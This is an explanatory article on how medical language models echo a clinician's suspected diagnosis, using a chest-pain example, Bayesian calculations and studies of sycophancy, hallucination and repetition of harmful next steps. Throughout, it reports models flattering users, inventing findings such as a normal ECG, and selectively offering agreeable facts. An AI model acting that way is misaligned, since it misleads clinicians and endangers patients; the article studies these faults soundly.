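# Checking AI diagnoses that may echo the clinician's own expectations

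## How an AI diagnosis can come to repeat what the doctor already thinks

Doctors use language models, which are AI systems that produce text, to suggest diagnoses and next steps from a description of a patient, often as a second opinion on an idea they already have. The answer can contain invented facts, and it can repeat the doctor's own idea as though it came from a separate analysis. Clinicians and health systems have several checks against these two faults, and researchers have begun to measure how well the checks work and how much time they take.

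In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man has a burning pain in the middle of his chest. It started last night after a heavy meal, and he was sweating. His doctor types this into a language model, adds "I think this is reflux", and asks for a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. Reflux, in which stomach acid rises into the gullet, is common and seldom dangerous, but a heart attack can feel much the same.

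The answer can contain an ordinary error. For example, the model might wrongly rank a strained chest muscle first, and would have done so whatever the doctor had added. The answer can also contain a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or that the model's source (the patient record, a guideline, an image) does not support. The model might write "The normal ECG makes a cardiac cause unlikely" when nobody has done an ECG, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Or the answer can echo the doctor's view. The model would have ranked a heart attack first from the description alone, but it ranks reflux first when the prompt includes the doctor's five extra words. These faults can easily occur together, as when an invented normal ECG makes an echoed diagnosis of reflux look well argued.

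Hallucination is harder to define than it first seems, because a statement can be sound even if it is missing from the record. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026), a paper from a company that sells AI to clinicians, gives an example close to this case. A patient describes burning pain after meals, pain that wakes him at night, and six months of daily ibuprofen. Nobody says "reflux" or "ulcer", but a competent doctor would write both down as working diagnoses, and a model may do the same. If the patient denies any family history and the note reports a family history of diabetes, however, nothing in the conversation supports the note.

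An AI diagnosis is an echo if the model would have given a different one without the doctor's remark. An echo can still be correct. Suppose a doctor suggests reflux, the model agrees because of that remark, and the patient does have reflux. The agreement is worthless as a second opinion, because the model would also have agreed if the patient were having a heart attack. A model that always agrees with the doctor is right exactly as often as the doctor.

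Testing whether a clinician's remark influenced an AI's diagnosis requires comparing several answers given with the remark and several given without it, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published hospital cases and 20 runs per case in each condition. The models' answers included the correct diagnosis more often when the clinician's list contained it. The researchers could not determine how much of that gain came from better reasoning and how much from copying.

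### From the prompt to the answer

A language model writes its answer in small pieces and computes each piece from all the text it has been given, including the standing instructions from whoever set up the tool, the case, the doctor's remarks and any earlier exchange. The burning pain and the doctor's suspicion are both part of that text. The model can pick up from the wording that one is a finding and the other an opinion, and instructions can stress the difference, but neither guarantees that the opinion won't affect the answer. Lopez and colleagues instructed every model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, but the clinician's diagnoses still appeared in the answers.

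Giving the remark some weight is reasonable. Doctors who suspect reflux are often right, and they have seen the patient. The trouble is that training can add a reward for agreement as such. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then adjust the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what follows if the raters lean towards agreement. In idealised form, training reweights the old answers like this:

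$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* a possible answer, π the probability of giving that answer, *r* the learned score and β how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. As a made-up example, suppose that 20 in 100 answers to the chest-pain prompt agreed with "reflux" before this training, and that every agreeing answer scores one point more than every answer that disagrees. With β at 1, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, so about 40 in 100 answers now agree. If only 1 answer in 1,000 had agreed before, the same training would raise that to fewer than 3 in 1,000. Agreement therefore grows most where the answers were already divided before this training. Doctors are presumably also most inclined to ask in those cases.

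Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters might prefer answers that agree with the user's belief. Raters may find such answers more supportive even when they don't share the belief, or they may share it and reward answers that match their own view. They conjecture that if the second explanation accounts for much of the preference, the bias should be worst where people rate answers to their own questions.

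They also looked for the bias in publicly available reward models. To each of a set of factual questions they added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and had the reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On the rest, the corrections scored higher, and selecting for high scores made agreement rarer. Training on ratings therefore encourages agreement on some questions and discourages it on others. The questions tested general knowledge, so the share could well be different for medical prompts.

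Developers have seen the effect in products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Models can also agree with a false claim when they have the information to recognize the error. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes an experiment on older models in which researchers first confirmed that the models could match brand names of drugs to generic ones. They then asked for a note advising patients to avoid Tylenol because of new side effects and take acetaminophen instead, although the two are the same drug. All three GPT models in the experiment complied every time with requests of this kind.

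### How the expectation gets in

A doctor can steer an AI toward a diagnosis most plainly by stating it, as in "I think this is reflux." A question can have much the same effect. "Is this reflux?" names only one possible diagnosis, and "This is reflux, right?" is more leading still. The premise of a question can also be leading. "Given that the pain followed a heavy meal, is this reflux?" describes the meal accurately but omits the patient's sweating.

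*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests models on differently worded versions of the same question, including 100 medical cases in which the evidence stays fixed. Some versions are negated ("This is not reflux, correct?"), so a model cannot score well by always saying yes. Models with good average accuracy could still fail almost every case when they had to answer all of its phrasings correctly. Kim and colleagues argue that this fault differs from yielding to a user, because the model reasons from an assumption in the question without any pressure from the user. They may be right, but in both situations a doctor who suspects reflux sees it at the top of the list.

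Even the order in which a doctor presents findings can reflect what the doctor suspects. *CLIMB* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on constructed consultations in which the patient had two equally severe conditions, and the model identified the one whose findings came first about twice as often as the other. A doctor who suspects reflux will naturally mention the meal first and the sweating later, if at all.

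A model may also change its diagnosis when the doctor pushes back. For example, the model answers "heart attack", the doctor replies "Are you sure? It really sounds like reflux", and the model switches to reflux. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of pushback by having a simulated patient repeat a belief over three turns without adding any symptoms. Because the model received no new information, any move towards the belief counts as yielding. The user in that experiment was a patient, so it applies to doctors only by analogy, but one finding carries over well. Voicing doubt without naming an alternative changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the personas who argued for a specific one. Almost half of all the changes were to a third diagnosis that nobody had proposed.

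*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) describes a sycophantic event as a model dropping a correct diagnosis for the user's wrong suggestion, but its formula counts any departure from the correct diagnosis. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish a model that follows the user from one that is merely unstable under questioning.

In the last route, the doctor says nothing about the suspected diagnosis, but the model reads the record, where someone at the front desk wrote "?reflux". In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) planted unconfirmed diagnoses in the records of hospital patients and asked models to summarise the stay. Their main model included the planted diagnosis in its summary in roughly 16–25% of cases, nearly always as a possibility, and the usual quality scores for summaries did not detect it. The records were old, the planted text was artificial,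 and the task was to summarise rather than diagnose. Still, a doctor who avoids mentioning reflux may be passing on a colleague's guess through the record.

### Sycophancy, content steering and good reasons

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes or prefers, whether or not it is correct. It is often obvious, as in "You're right, this does sound like reflux." Lopez and colleagues studied a less obvious form they call content steering, in which the clinician's own diagnoses or plans appear in the model's supposedly independent answer, beyond what it would have produced alone. The man's doctor gets a ranked list with reflux first and, among the next steps, the trial of antacids the doctor had mentioned, with nothing to show where those items came from.

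One can measure content steering by comparing how much the model's list of diagnoses overlaps with the doctor's before and after the model is given the doctor's list. Suppose the doctor names four conditions. The model lists two of them when given only the case, and all four when also given the doctor's list. Overlap rises from 50% to 100%, so the steering is 50 percentage points. Using the raw overlap of 100% would overstate the steering, because two competent readers of the same case will often agree without any influence.

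Steering in this sense is not automatically bad, since the doctor may have thought of something that belongs on the list. A model should also change its answer for a good reason. If the doctor adds that the ECG and two blood tests for heart damage, taken hours apart, are normal, the model should rank reflux higher. If the doctor only says "I see a lot of reflux", the ranking should change little, and it should not change further if the doctor repeats the remark. Real remarks often fall between new test results and mere opinion, because an experienced doctor's hunch may rest on something about the patient that the doctor didn't include in the prompt.

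Lopez and colleagues therefore measured both how often a model with a wrong diagnosis switched after a clinician argued for the right one (which they call corrigibility) and how often a model with the right diagnosis kept it despite an argument for a wrong one (resilience). Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. A few switched after nearly every argument, while others rarely changed their diagnosis, even when the clinician was right. So a model that never echoes the clinician could also be of little help when the clinician has noticed something real.

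### Checking an answer and testing the check

Verification means checking one AI output before acting on it. For example, a doctor reads "normal ECG" in the output, opens the record, and finds no ECG. Validation means measuring how many errors a verification method catches, how many it misses, and how often it flags correct outputs as errors. This requires a reference standard, which is the judgement or later finding that counts as the truth.

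A check that looks strict can still be poor. Augnito Research had a language model compare the statements in AI-written notes with 100 consultation transcripts and flag whatever nobody had explicitly said. It flagged 35% of statements on average, while human annotators flagged 10%. Most of the extra flags were for ordinary clinical inferences, such as a diagnosis of reflux that nobody had stated. With revised instructions and a medical reference database, the model flagged 9%. This is close to the annotators' rate, but the averages alone do not show whether the model and the annotators flagged the same statements.

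Liu and colleagues made the more informative comparison, item by item. They used a language model to label whether a planted diagnosis had carried over, and a clinician on their team judged 24 pairs of summaries without seeing the labels. The model and the clinician agreed on 22. The model found all ten carried-over diagnoses the clinician found, so both disagreements were false alarms among the other fourteen. But with only ten such cases, a labeller that misses one in ten would still find them all about a third of the time.

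Different faults also need different checks. Comparing every statement with the patient's record exposes the invented ECG, but it won't detect an AI diagnosis that gets every fact right while taking its ranking of the possible conditions from the doctor.

### Influence in both directions

Doctors can also follow the model because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested two sequences with 70 physicians, one in which the AI system gave its analysis first and one in which the doctor did. Showing the AI's analysis first risks anchoring the doctor on it, while letting the doctor go first risks anchoring the AI on the doctor's view. The AI's supposedly independent list did match the doctor's far more often when the doctor went first.

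Suppose now that the man is having a heart attack. A doctoral thesis by Rosenbacke (2025) classifies the ways a doctor and an AI can together reach the wrong answer. The doctor might suspect reflux and ignore the model's answer of "heart attack", or suspect a heart attack but switch to reflux because of the model's answer. In both cases, the disagreement might prompt someone to order an ECG. In false confirmation, the model gives the same wrong answer as the doctor, so neither answer is questioned. The man would be sent home if both the doctor and the model diagnosed reflux.

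*AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) summarises a dispute among ethicists over how worrying it is that an AI may repeat what the doctor already thinks. Kempt and Nagel would accept an AI as the second opinion unless it diverges significantly from the first doctor. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether the AI agrees or not. Kempt and Nagel's rule saves specialists a great deal of time, but it misses every case where the AI confirms a wrong diagnosis, because no second doctor is consulted when the AI agrees with the first.

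An AI can wrongly confirm a doctor's diagnosis without copying the doctor's opinion. Even if the prompt never mentions reflux, the model may give too much weight to the heavy meal, just as the doctor did. But a model that reaches its diagnosis independently has at least some chance of disagreeing. That chance is lost if the model only repeats the doctor's opinion, and the doctor may then become more confident after seeing their own view repeated.

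### Where doctors use these tools

Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports an October 2026 study of 950,000 US clinicians and OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers medical questions. The service's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of queries, far less than treatment, but 13.9% of 270 million queries would still be about 37 million. The published summary gives no figure for how many of those included the clinician's own suspected diagnosis.

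In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17% of physicians reported using AI for help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% for AI use is less exact, since it includes 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The share using AI to summarize patients' charts rose from 12% to 28% over the same two years, and those summaries can repeat an old tentative diagnosis, such as "?reflux".

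AI tools are moving into clinical care. The Miami Herald described established medical reference works adding chatbots, makers of note-taking software adding decision support, and OpenAI launching a ChatGPT for Clinicians. The CNN article *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* (Ruprecht, 2026) reports that many doctors also use chatbots their employers have not approved. In the same article, Ida Sim, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, says that specialised medical chatbots are less prone to sycophancy than general ones, but Ruprecht cites no measurement of this.

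## What an AI's agreement is worth, by calculation

A doctor who suspects reflux and gets the same answer from a language model will feel more confident. How much more confident the doctor should be depends on how often the model would also agree with a wrong diagnosis. Agreement is like a positive blood test, which means little if healthy people test positive almost as often as sick people.

### Agreement as a test result

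The figures in this and the other worked examples are illustrative. Suppose the doctor is 60% sure that reflux explains the man's chest pain. Among 100 such patients, 60 have reflux and 40 have something else. An independent model, which never sees the doctor's suspicion, agrees with the doctor 80% of the time when the doctor is right and 10% of the time when the doctor is wrong. It therefore answers "reflux" for 48 of the 60 patients who have it and for 4 of the 40 who don't. Of these 52 agreements, 48 are correct, so the doctor should now be about 92% sure.

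If the prompt includes "I think this is reflux", an agreeable model might agree 95% of the time when the doctor is right and 60% of the time when the doctor is wrong. If the doctor is right in 60 of 100 cases, the model would agree correctly in 57 cases and mistakenly in 24, so the doctor should be only about 70% sure of a diagnosis the model agrees with.

Both results follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

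$$\frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(\text{not } R \mid A)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(A \mid \text{not } R)}$$

Here *R* means that the doctor is right and *A* that the model agrees. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is 8 for the independent model and about 1.6 for the agreeable one. The odds that the doctor is right start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and rise to 12 if the independent model agrees, but only to about 2.4 if the agreeable one does. *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of the statistics of such tests, counts a ratio between 5 and 10 as strong evidence and anything above 10 as convincing, so the agreeable model's ratio is far too low to count as either.

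The same calculation applies to disagreement. The independent model disagrees with the doctor about 12 of the patients who have reflux and 36 of those who don't, so its disagreement should lower the doctor's confidence to 25%. The agreeable model disagrees about 3 patients with reflux and 16 without, so its disagreement should lower the doctor's confidence to about 16%.

| Model | Agrees when doctor is right | Agrees when doctor is wrong | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement |
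|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 10% | 92% | 25% |
| Agreeable | 95% | 60% | 70% | 16% |
| Pure echo | 100% | 100% | 60% | (never disagrees) |

So a doctor should take an objection from an agreeable model very seriously, more so than one from an independent model. But the doctor can't rely on the agreeable model to object to a wrong diagnosis, because it objects to only 16 of the 40, while the independent model objects to 36.

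In practice the doctor rarely knows these rates, although experiments like that of Lopez and colleagues can measure how often a model follows a clinician who is wrong. A doctor who mistakes the agreeable model for an independent one will feel 92% sure but be right in only 70% of such cases. People seem prone to this mistake. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2008) found that participants judged more accurately when they drew on independent opinions, but felt more confident when the opinions depended on one another and so agreed.

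Asking again doesn't help much either. If the agreeable model agrees three times and the doctor multiplies the odds by 1.6 each time, the doctor's confidence rises to about 86%. That would be correct only if each answer were new evidence, but a model that reads the same remark three times is likely to respond to it in the same way. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), on groups of AI agents that discuss a case, recommends counting a later agent's agreement as assurance only if that agent returns to the source material and adds something, such as new evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim.

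### When the model selects the evidence

A model also gives reasons, and a sycophantic model may select reasons that fit the doctor's idea. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) works out how this affects a user who reasons perfectly. The user forms beliefs from some initial evidence, then tells a chatbot one hypothesis, chosen at random according to the probability the user assigns to each. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and supplies evidence from the real world, so the user approaches the truth over time. A sycophantic chatbot supplies evidence that would be expected if the hypothesis were true, and the user treats it as evidence from the real world.

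For example, suppose 100 doctors are each 60% sure of reflux and otherwise suspect a heart attack. Sixty of them tell the model "reflux" and forty tell it "heart attack". The model then offers each doctor one more piece of evidence, which normally points to reflux in 80% of reflux cases and 40% of heart attacks. By Bayes' rule, evidence pointing to reflux should raise a doctor's confidence in reflux to 75%, and evidence pointing to a heart attack should lower it to 33%. But the model chose the evidence as if each doctor's guess were correct, so it points to reflux for 80% of the doctors who said "reflux" and 40% of those who said "heart attack". On average, the first group ends up 67% sure of reflux and the second 50%. Each group has moved towards its own guess without learning anything about the patients, and the average over all 100 doctors is still 60%, whatever the patients have.

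Batista and Griffiths proved that this holds in general:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The left side is the average belief in a hypothesis *h* after the chatbot's evidence *d*₁, and the right side is the belief from the initial evidence *d*₀ alone. The two are equal because the sycophantic chatbot produces each piece of evidence exactly as often as the user expected. But if the chatbot keeps supplying evidence for the same hypothesis, the individual user becomes more and more certain of it.

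An experiment tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increasing by 2". After each guess, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave another sequence that obeyed the true rule. When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale. With the chatbot's default behavior, only 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by 5 points. Instructing the chatbot to confirm each guess gave similar results, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by nearly 10 points.

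The effect on confidence is better established than the effect on discovery. Participants whose guesses the chatbot deliberately contradicted found the rule 14.1% of the time, which was not significantly more than the 8.4% among those whose guesses it confirmed. The gap between random sequences and default behavior came from an exploratory comparison, and the random group lost the most participants before the final confidence rating. The number puzzle also had low stakes, and the chatbot controlled all the new evidence, whereas a doctor can get evidence elsewhere, for example by ordering an ECG.

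A chatbot can mislead in this way without stating anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user. Even when the chatbot could state only true facts, choosing the agreeable ones made users more likely to become 99% sure of something false. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The simulated conversations ran to 100 rounds, far more than a doctor has time for, so the rates don't carry over to a consultation. But a model could easily mention the man's heavy meal and leave out his sweating, and a doctor who compared each statement with the record would find no error.

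### How far should a model change its mind?

When a model moves towards the doctor's diagnosis, it may be deferring to the doctor or responding to new information. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) distinguish these by comparing the change in the model's probability estimate with the change that Bayes' rule warrants. They ask the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. From these answers they calculate what the model's estimate should be given the evidence, then ask the model for its new estimate.

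Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance of reflux and a 60% chance of heart attack, and estimates that the first blood test is normal in 90% of reflux cases and 30% of heart attacks. After a normal result, the chance of reflux should rise to 67% by Bayes' rule. If the model gives 85% instead, it has raised the chance more than its own estimates justify. Nobody needs to know the right diagnosis to make this check, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong about the patient.

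One objection to any such measurement is that a doctor's opinion is itself evidence. Atwell and colleagues addressed this by asking each question in three ways: with no opinion, with a named third person's opinion, and with the same opinion stated as the user's own ("I believe"). If models changed their answers only because opinions are informative, the user's opinion should have no more effect than the third person's.

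The user's opinion shifted models more than a third person's did in all six models for which Atwell and colleagues report these shifts, but the size of the difference varied greatly. From a starting estimate of 60%, the average extra shift would move Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 62% and the smallest Llama model to about 83%. In GPT-4o-mini, a third person's opinion produced about four fifths of the shift that the user's did, so a test without that comparison would have greatly overstated the user's special influence. The user's opinion also tended to move models further from the Bayesian answer when they had previously moved too much, and closer to it when they had moved too little, an improvement that Atwell and colleagues regard as accidental.

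For doctors, the comparison only partly answers the objection. The tasks were predicting how conversations end and judging whether actions are moral or culturally acceptable, and neither the user nor the third person had special knowledge. A doctor at the bedside has such knowledge and may deserve the extra weight. The Bayesian benchmark also leaves out the opinion, so even a reasonable allowance for the doctor's view would count as an error.

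Even if the model weighs the doctor's opinion correctly, its answer cannot serve as an independent second opinion. Suppose the model would put the probability of reflux at 50% from the description alone, but the doctor's remark raises it to 75% because doctors who suspect reflux are often right. The 75% may be the best single estimate, but it already includes the doctor's opinion. If the doctor then treats it as fresh support and becomes more confident, that opinion has counted twice.

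Making models agree less often isn't enough to fix this. Suppose developers cut the agreeable model's rate of agreement by a fifth, from 95% to 76% for correct diagnoses and from 60% to 48% for incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is still 1.6, so agreement still raises the doctor's confidence only to 70%. Disagreement becomes much less informative, because the model now objects to 24% of correct diagnoses instead of 5%. It lowers the doctor's confidence only to 41%, instead of 16%.

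Real models show signs of this trade-off. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct.

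Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained small models to keep correct answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, a Llama model gave way 33 percentage points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a mistake when given real evidence. This trade-off is common but not inevitable, since the same kind of training improved both behaviors on another set of questions.

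### What a flag is worth

Bayes' rule also applies to automatic detectors that flag suspect AI outputs. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of these while also flagging 10% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct outputs. Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are real errors. In general,

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

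where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags, and *f* the share of correct outputs that it flags.

A clinician would have to check more than three flags, on average, to find one error. Unflagged outputs are more reliable, since only 10 of the 865 are wrong, or about 1.2%. Reducing false alarms would make flags more reliable, and by much more than catching additional errors would. If the detector caught every error but still flagged 10% of correct outputs, only 34% of its flags would mark real errors. If it instead caught the same number of errors as now but flagged only 2% of correct outputs, that share would rise to 68%.

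A detector's precision (the share of its flags that are real) also depends heavily on how common errors are. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide for developers of medical tests, gives the example of a test that catches 90% of cases and raises a false alarm in 20% of healthy people. If half the people tested have the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but if 5% have it, only 19% are. A detector can therefore look excellent in a study where half the outputs contain errors, yet raise mostly false alarms in a clinic where few do. As models improve and make fewer errors, the flags from an unchanged detector become less reliable. Measured precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common errors were in the outputs used to test the detector.

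### Why two checks may not be much better than one

Adding a second check seems an obvious remedy for missed errors. If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, they both miss only 20% of 20%, or 4%. But if both miss the same errors, they still miss 20% together. Between these extremes,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

where *m* is the share that each check misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the two checks together miss 12%. The second check then catches only 40% of the errors that got past the first, although it catches 80% of errors overall.

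*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a stool test for bowel cancer that caught nine of ten cancers. If the results had been independent, repeating the test would be expected to raise the share caught to 99%. The repeat missed the same cancer as the first test, so the share stayed at 90%. It is not surprising that a repeated test tends to make the same mistakes, but ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate.

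Using a different language model for the second check may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went against it.

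A second check also adds false alarms. In the detector example, a clinician who investigates everything flagged by either of two independent checks finds 48 real errors instead of 40, but gets about 180 false alarms instead of 95. Correlated checks add fewer false alarms but also find fewer extra errors.

Two checks work best together when they fail for different reasons. A blind query, which asks the model for its diagnosis before showing it the doctor's, can catch an echo that a comparison with the patient's record misses, but it may well miss an invented ECG. If each check caught everything the other missed, together they would miss even less than 4%. But neither would catch a mistake that the doctor and the model made independently.

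## Experiments that tell a model what the doctor suspects

A model's agreement with a doctor is weaker evidence the more often the model also agrees with doctors who are wrong. Researchers measure this tendency with a paired-prompt test, in which they give a model the same case with and without a doctor's opinion and compare the answers.

For the man with chest pain, one prompt would contain the description and ask for a differential diagnosis. The other would contain the same text plus "I think this is reflux". Everything else stays the same, including the model, its settings and its standing instructions. Each prompt goes into a new conversation so that the first answer can't influence the second. Careful researchers repeat both prompts many times.

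Suppose the model ranks reflux first in 12 of 20 answers when the prompt includes the remark. If it also does so in 11 of 20 answers without the remark, the remark made little or no difference. If it does so in only 2 of 20, the remark probably accounts for about ten of the twelve. A researcher needs the answers without the remark as a baseline to tell these two cases apart.

When the answer is a list, researchers count how many of the clinician's items appear in it. Lopez and colleagues had GPT-5.1 match the items, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would count as the same diagnosis. A clinician checked the results and found that at least 95% of the reported matches were correct and that GPT-5.1 had identified at least 96% of the real ones.

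### Adding an expert's list, or a flawed one

The 61 cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes detailed accounts of difficult hospital cases along with the final diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues cut each account off before the doctors began to discuss it. From the discussion they assembled an expert opinion, which gave a list of possible diagnoses, including the correct one, and the next steps that had led to it. To imitate a clinician who had missed the diagnosis, they also made a flawed version that left out the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose.

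The experiment tested eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-80B and Llama 3.3 70B. Some of these have adjustable settings for how much they reason before answering, and counting the different settings separately gave 21 variants. Each variant answered every case 20 times from the description alone, 20 times with the expert opinion and 20 times with the flawed one.

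When the prompt included the expert's opinion, the share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The effect varied greatly between models. Gemini 3 Pro at its low reasoning setting listed about 11 percentage points more of the expert's diagnoses than it did without the opinion, while the version of Qwen3-80B that answers without extended reasoning listed 49 points more. The researchers also tested GPT-4o with lists written by practising clinicians, and its answers moved towards those too.

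The expert opinion increased how often the models listed the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every variant improved, by 9 to 44 points. The flawed opinion reduced it by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 variants. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 1.6 to 4.9 points, with no clear benefit from more reasoning.

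Part of the gain must come from copying. A model that ignored the patient and copied the expert's list would include the correct diagnosis every time, so a model that finds it in 75% of cases on its own could gain 25 percentage points without any reasoning. The correct diagnosis also moved into first place more often in all 21 variants. Copying the list doesn't by itself show which item to put first, but the expert's next steps may have, since they included the tests that led to the diagnosis.

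The gain of 20 points and the loss of 5 come from different kinds of cases, so the larger gain doesn't show that doctors should share their opinion. The gain comes when the doctor's list already contained the right diagnosis, so at best the model helps the doctor rank it. The loss comes when the doctor had missed it, which is when a second opinion matters most. The flawed opinion was also fairly mild, because it left out the right diagnosis but did not argue for a wrong one. A doctor who wrongly writes "I think this is reflux" may well do more damage.

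### Repeating harmful next steps

The flawed opinions contained 259 next steps, such as delaying a necessary treatment or ordering an unneeded invasive procedure. Clinicians rated each step's potential harm on a World Health Organization scale and judged 13 harmless. The table gives the share of the other 246 that the models repeated.

| Worst likely harm | All variants, in at least one of 20 answers | All variants, in more than half of the answers | GPT-4o, in at least one answer | Gemini 3 Pro (high reasoning), in at least one answer |
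|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 87.9% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 90.2% | 31.1% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Most variants repeated the more dangerous steps less often. GPT-4o repeated steps at nearly the same rate in every category except the most dangerous, where it still repeated more than three quarters. Judging by the percentages, that category held only 27 steps, so one step changes a model's figure by almost 4 points.

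A doctor usually reads one answer rather than 20, so the figures for at least one answer overstate the risk in a single consultation. The gap between the first two columns also suggests that discarding steps that appear in only a minority of repeated answers may help.

The table also doesn't show how often the models suggest harmful steps without the flawed opinion. Gemini 3 Pro repeated about a third of the harmful steps at least once, but most of these were probably steps it sometimes suggests anyway. Lopez and colleagues compared its answers with those it gave from the description alone, and found that the flawed opinion raised the share of harmful steps in an average answer by no more than about half a percentage point. For GPT-4o, the same comparison showed a rise of 34 percentage points.

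The models that resisted harmful steps also used helpful ones less. GPT-4o repeated 96% of the expert's helpful steps in more than half of its answers, while the Gemini models repeated only 51–55%.

### When the model and the clinician disagree

In a second experiment, Lopez and colleagues continued the conversations in which the model had listed the correct diagnosis, and asked it to choose the most likely diagnosis from its list. A simulated clinician then gave five reasons for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The table shows how often models accepted the correction (corrigibility) and how often they kept a correct choice (resilience).

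| Variant | Corrigibility | Resilience | Correct at the end, if the clinician is right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.4% | 50% |
| Qwen3-80B, no extended reasoning | 94% | 25% | 59% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 54% | 70% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26% | 94% | 60% |
| Qwen3-80B, extended reasoning | 12% | 93% | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Suppose a model and a clinician disagree about 100 patients, and each is right in 50 cases. GPT-5 without reasoning accepts the correction in about 43 of the 50 cases where the clinician is right. It keeps its own diagnosis in 27 of the 50 where the clinician is wrong, so it ends up correct in 70 of the 100.

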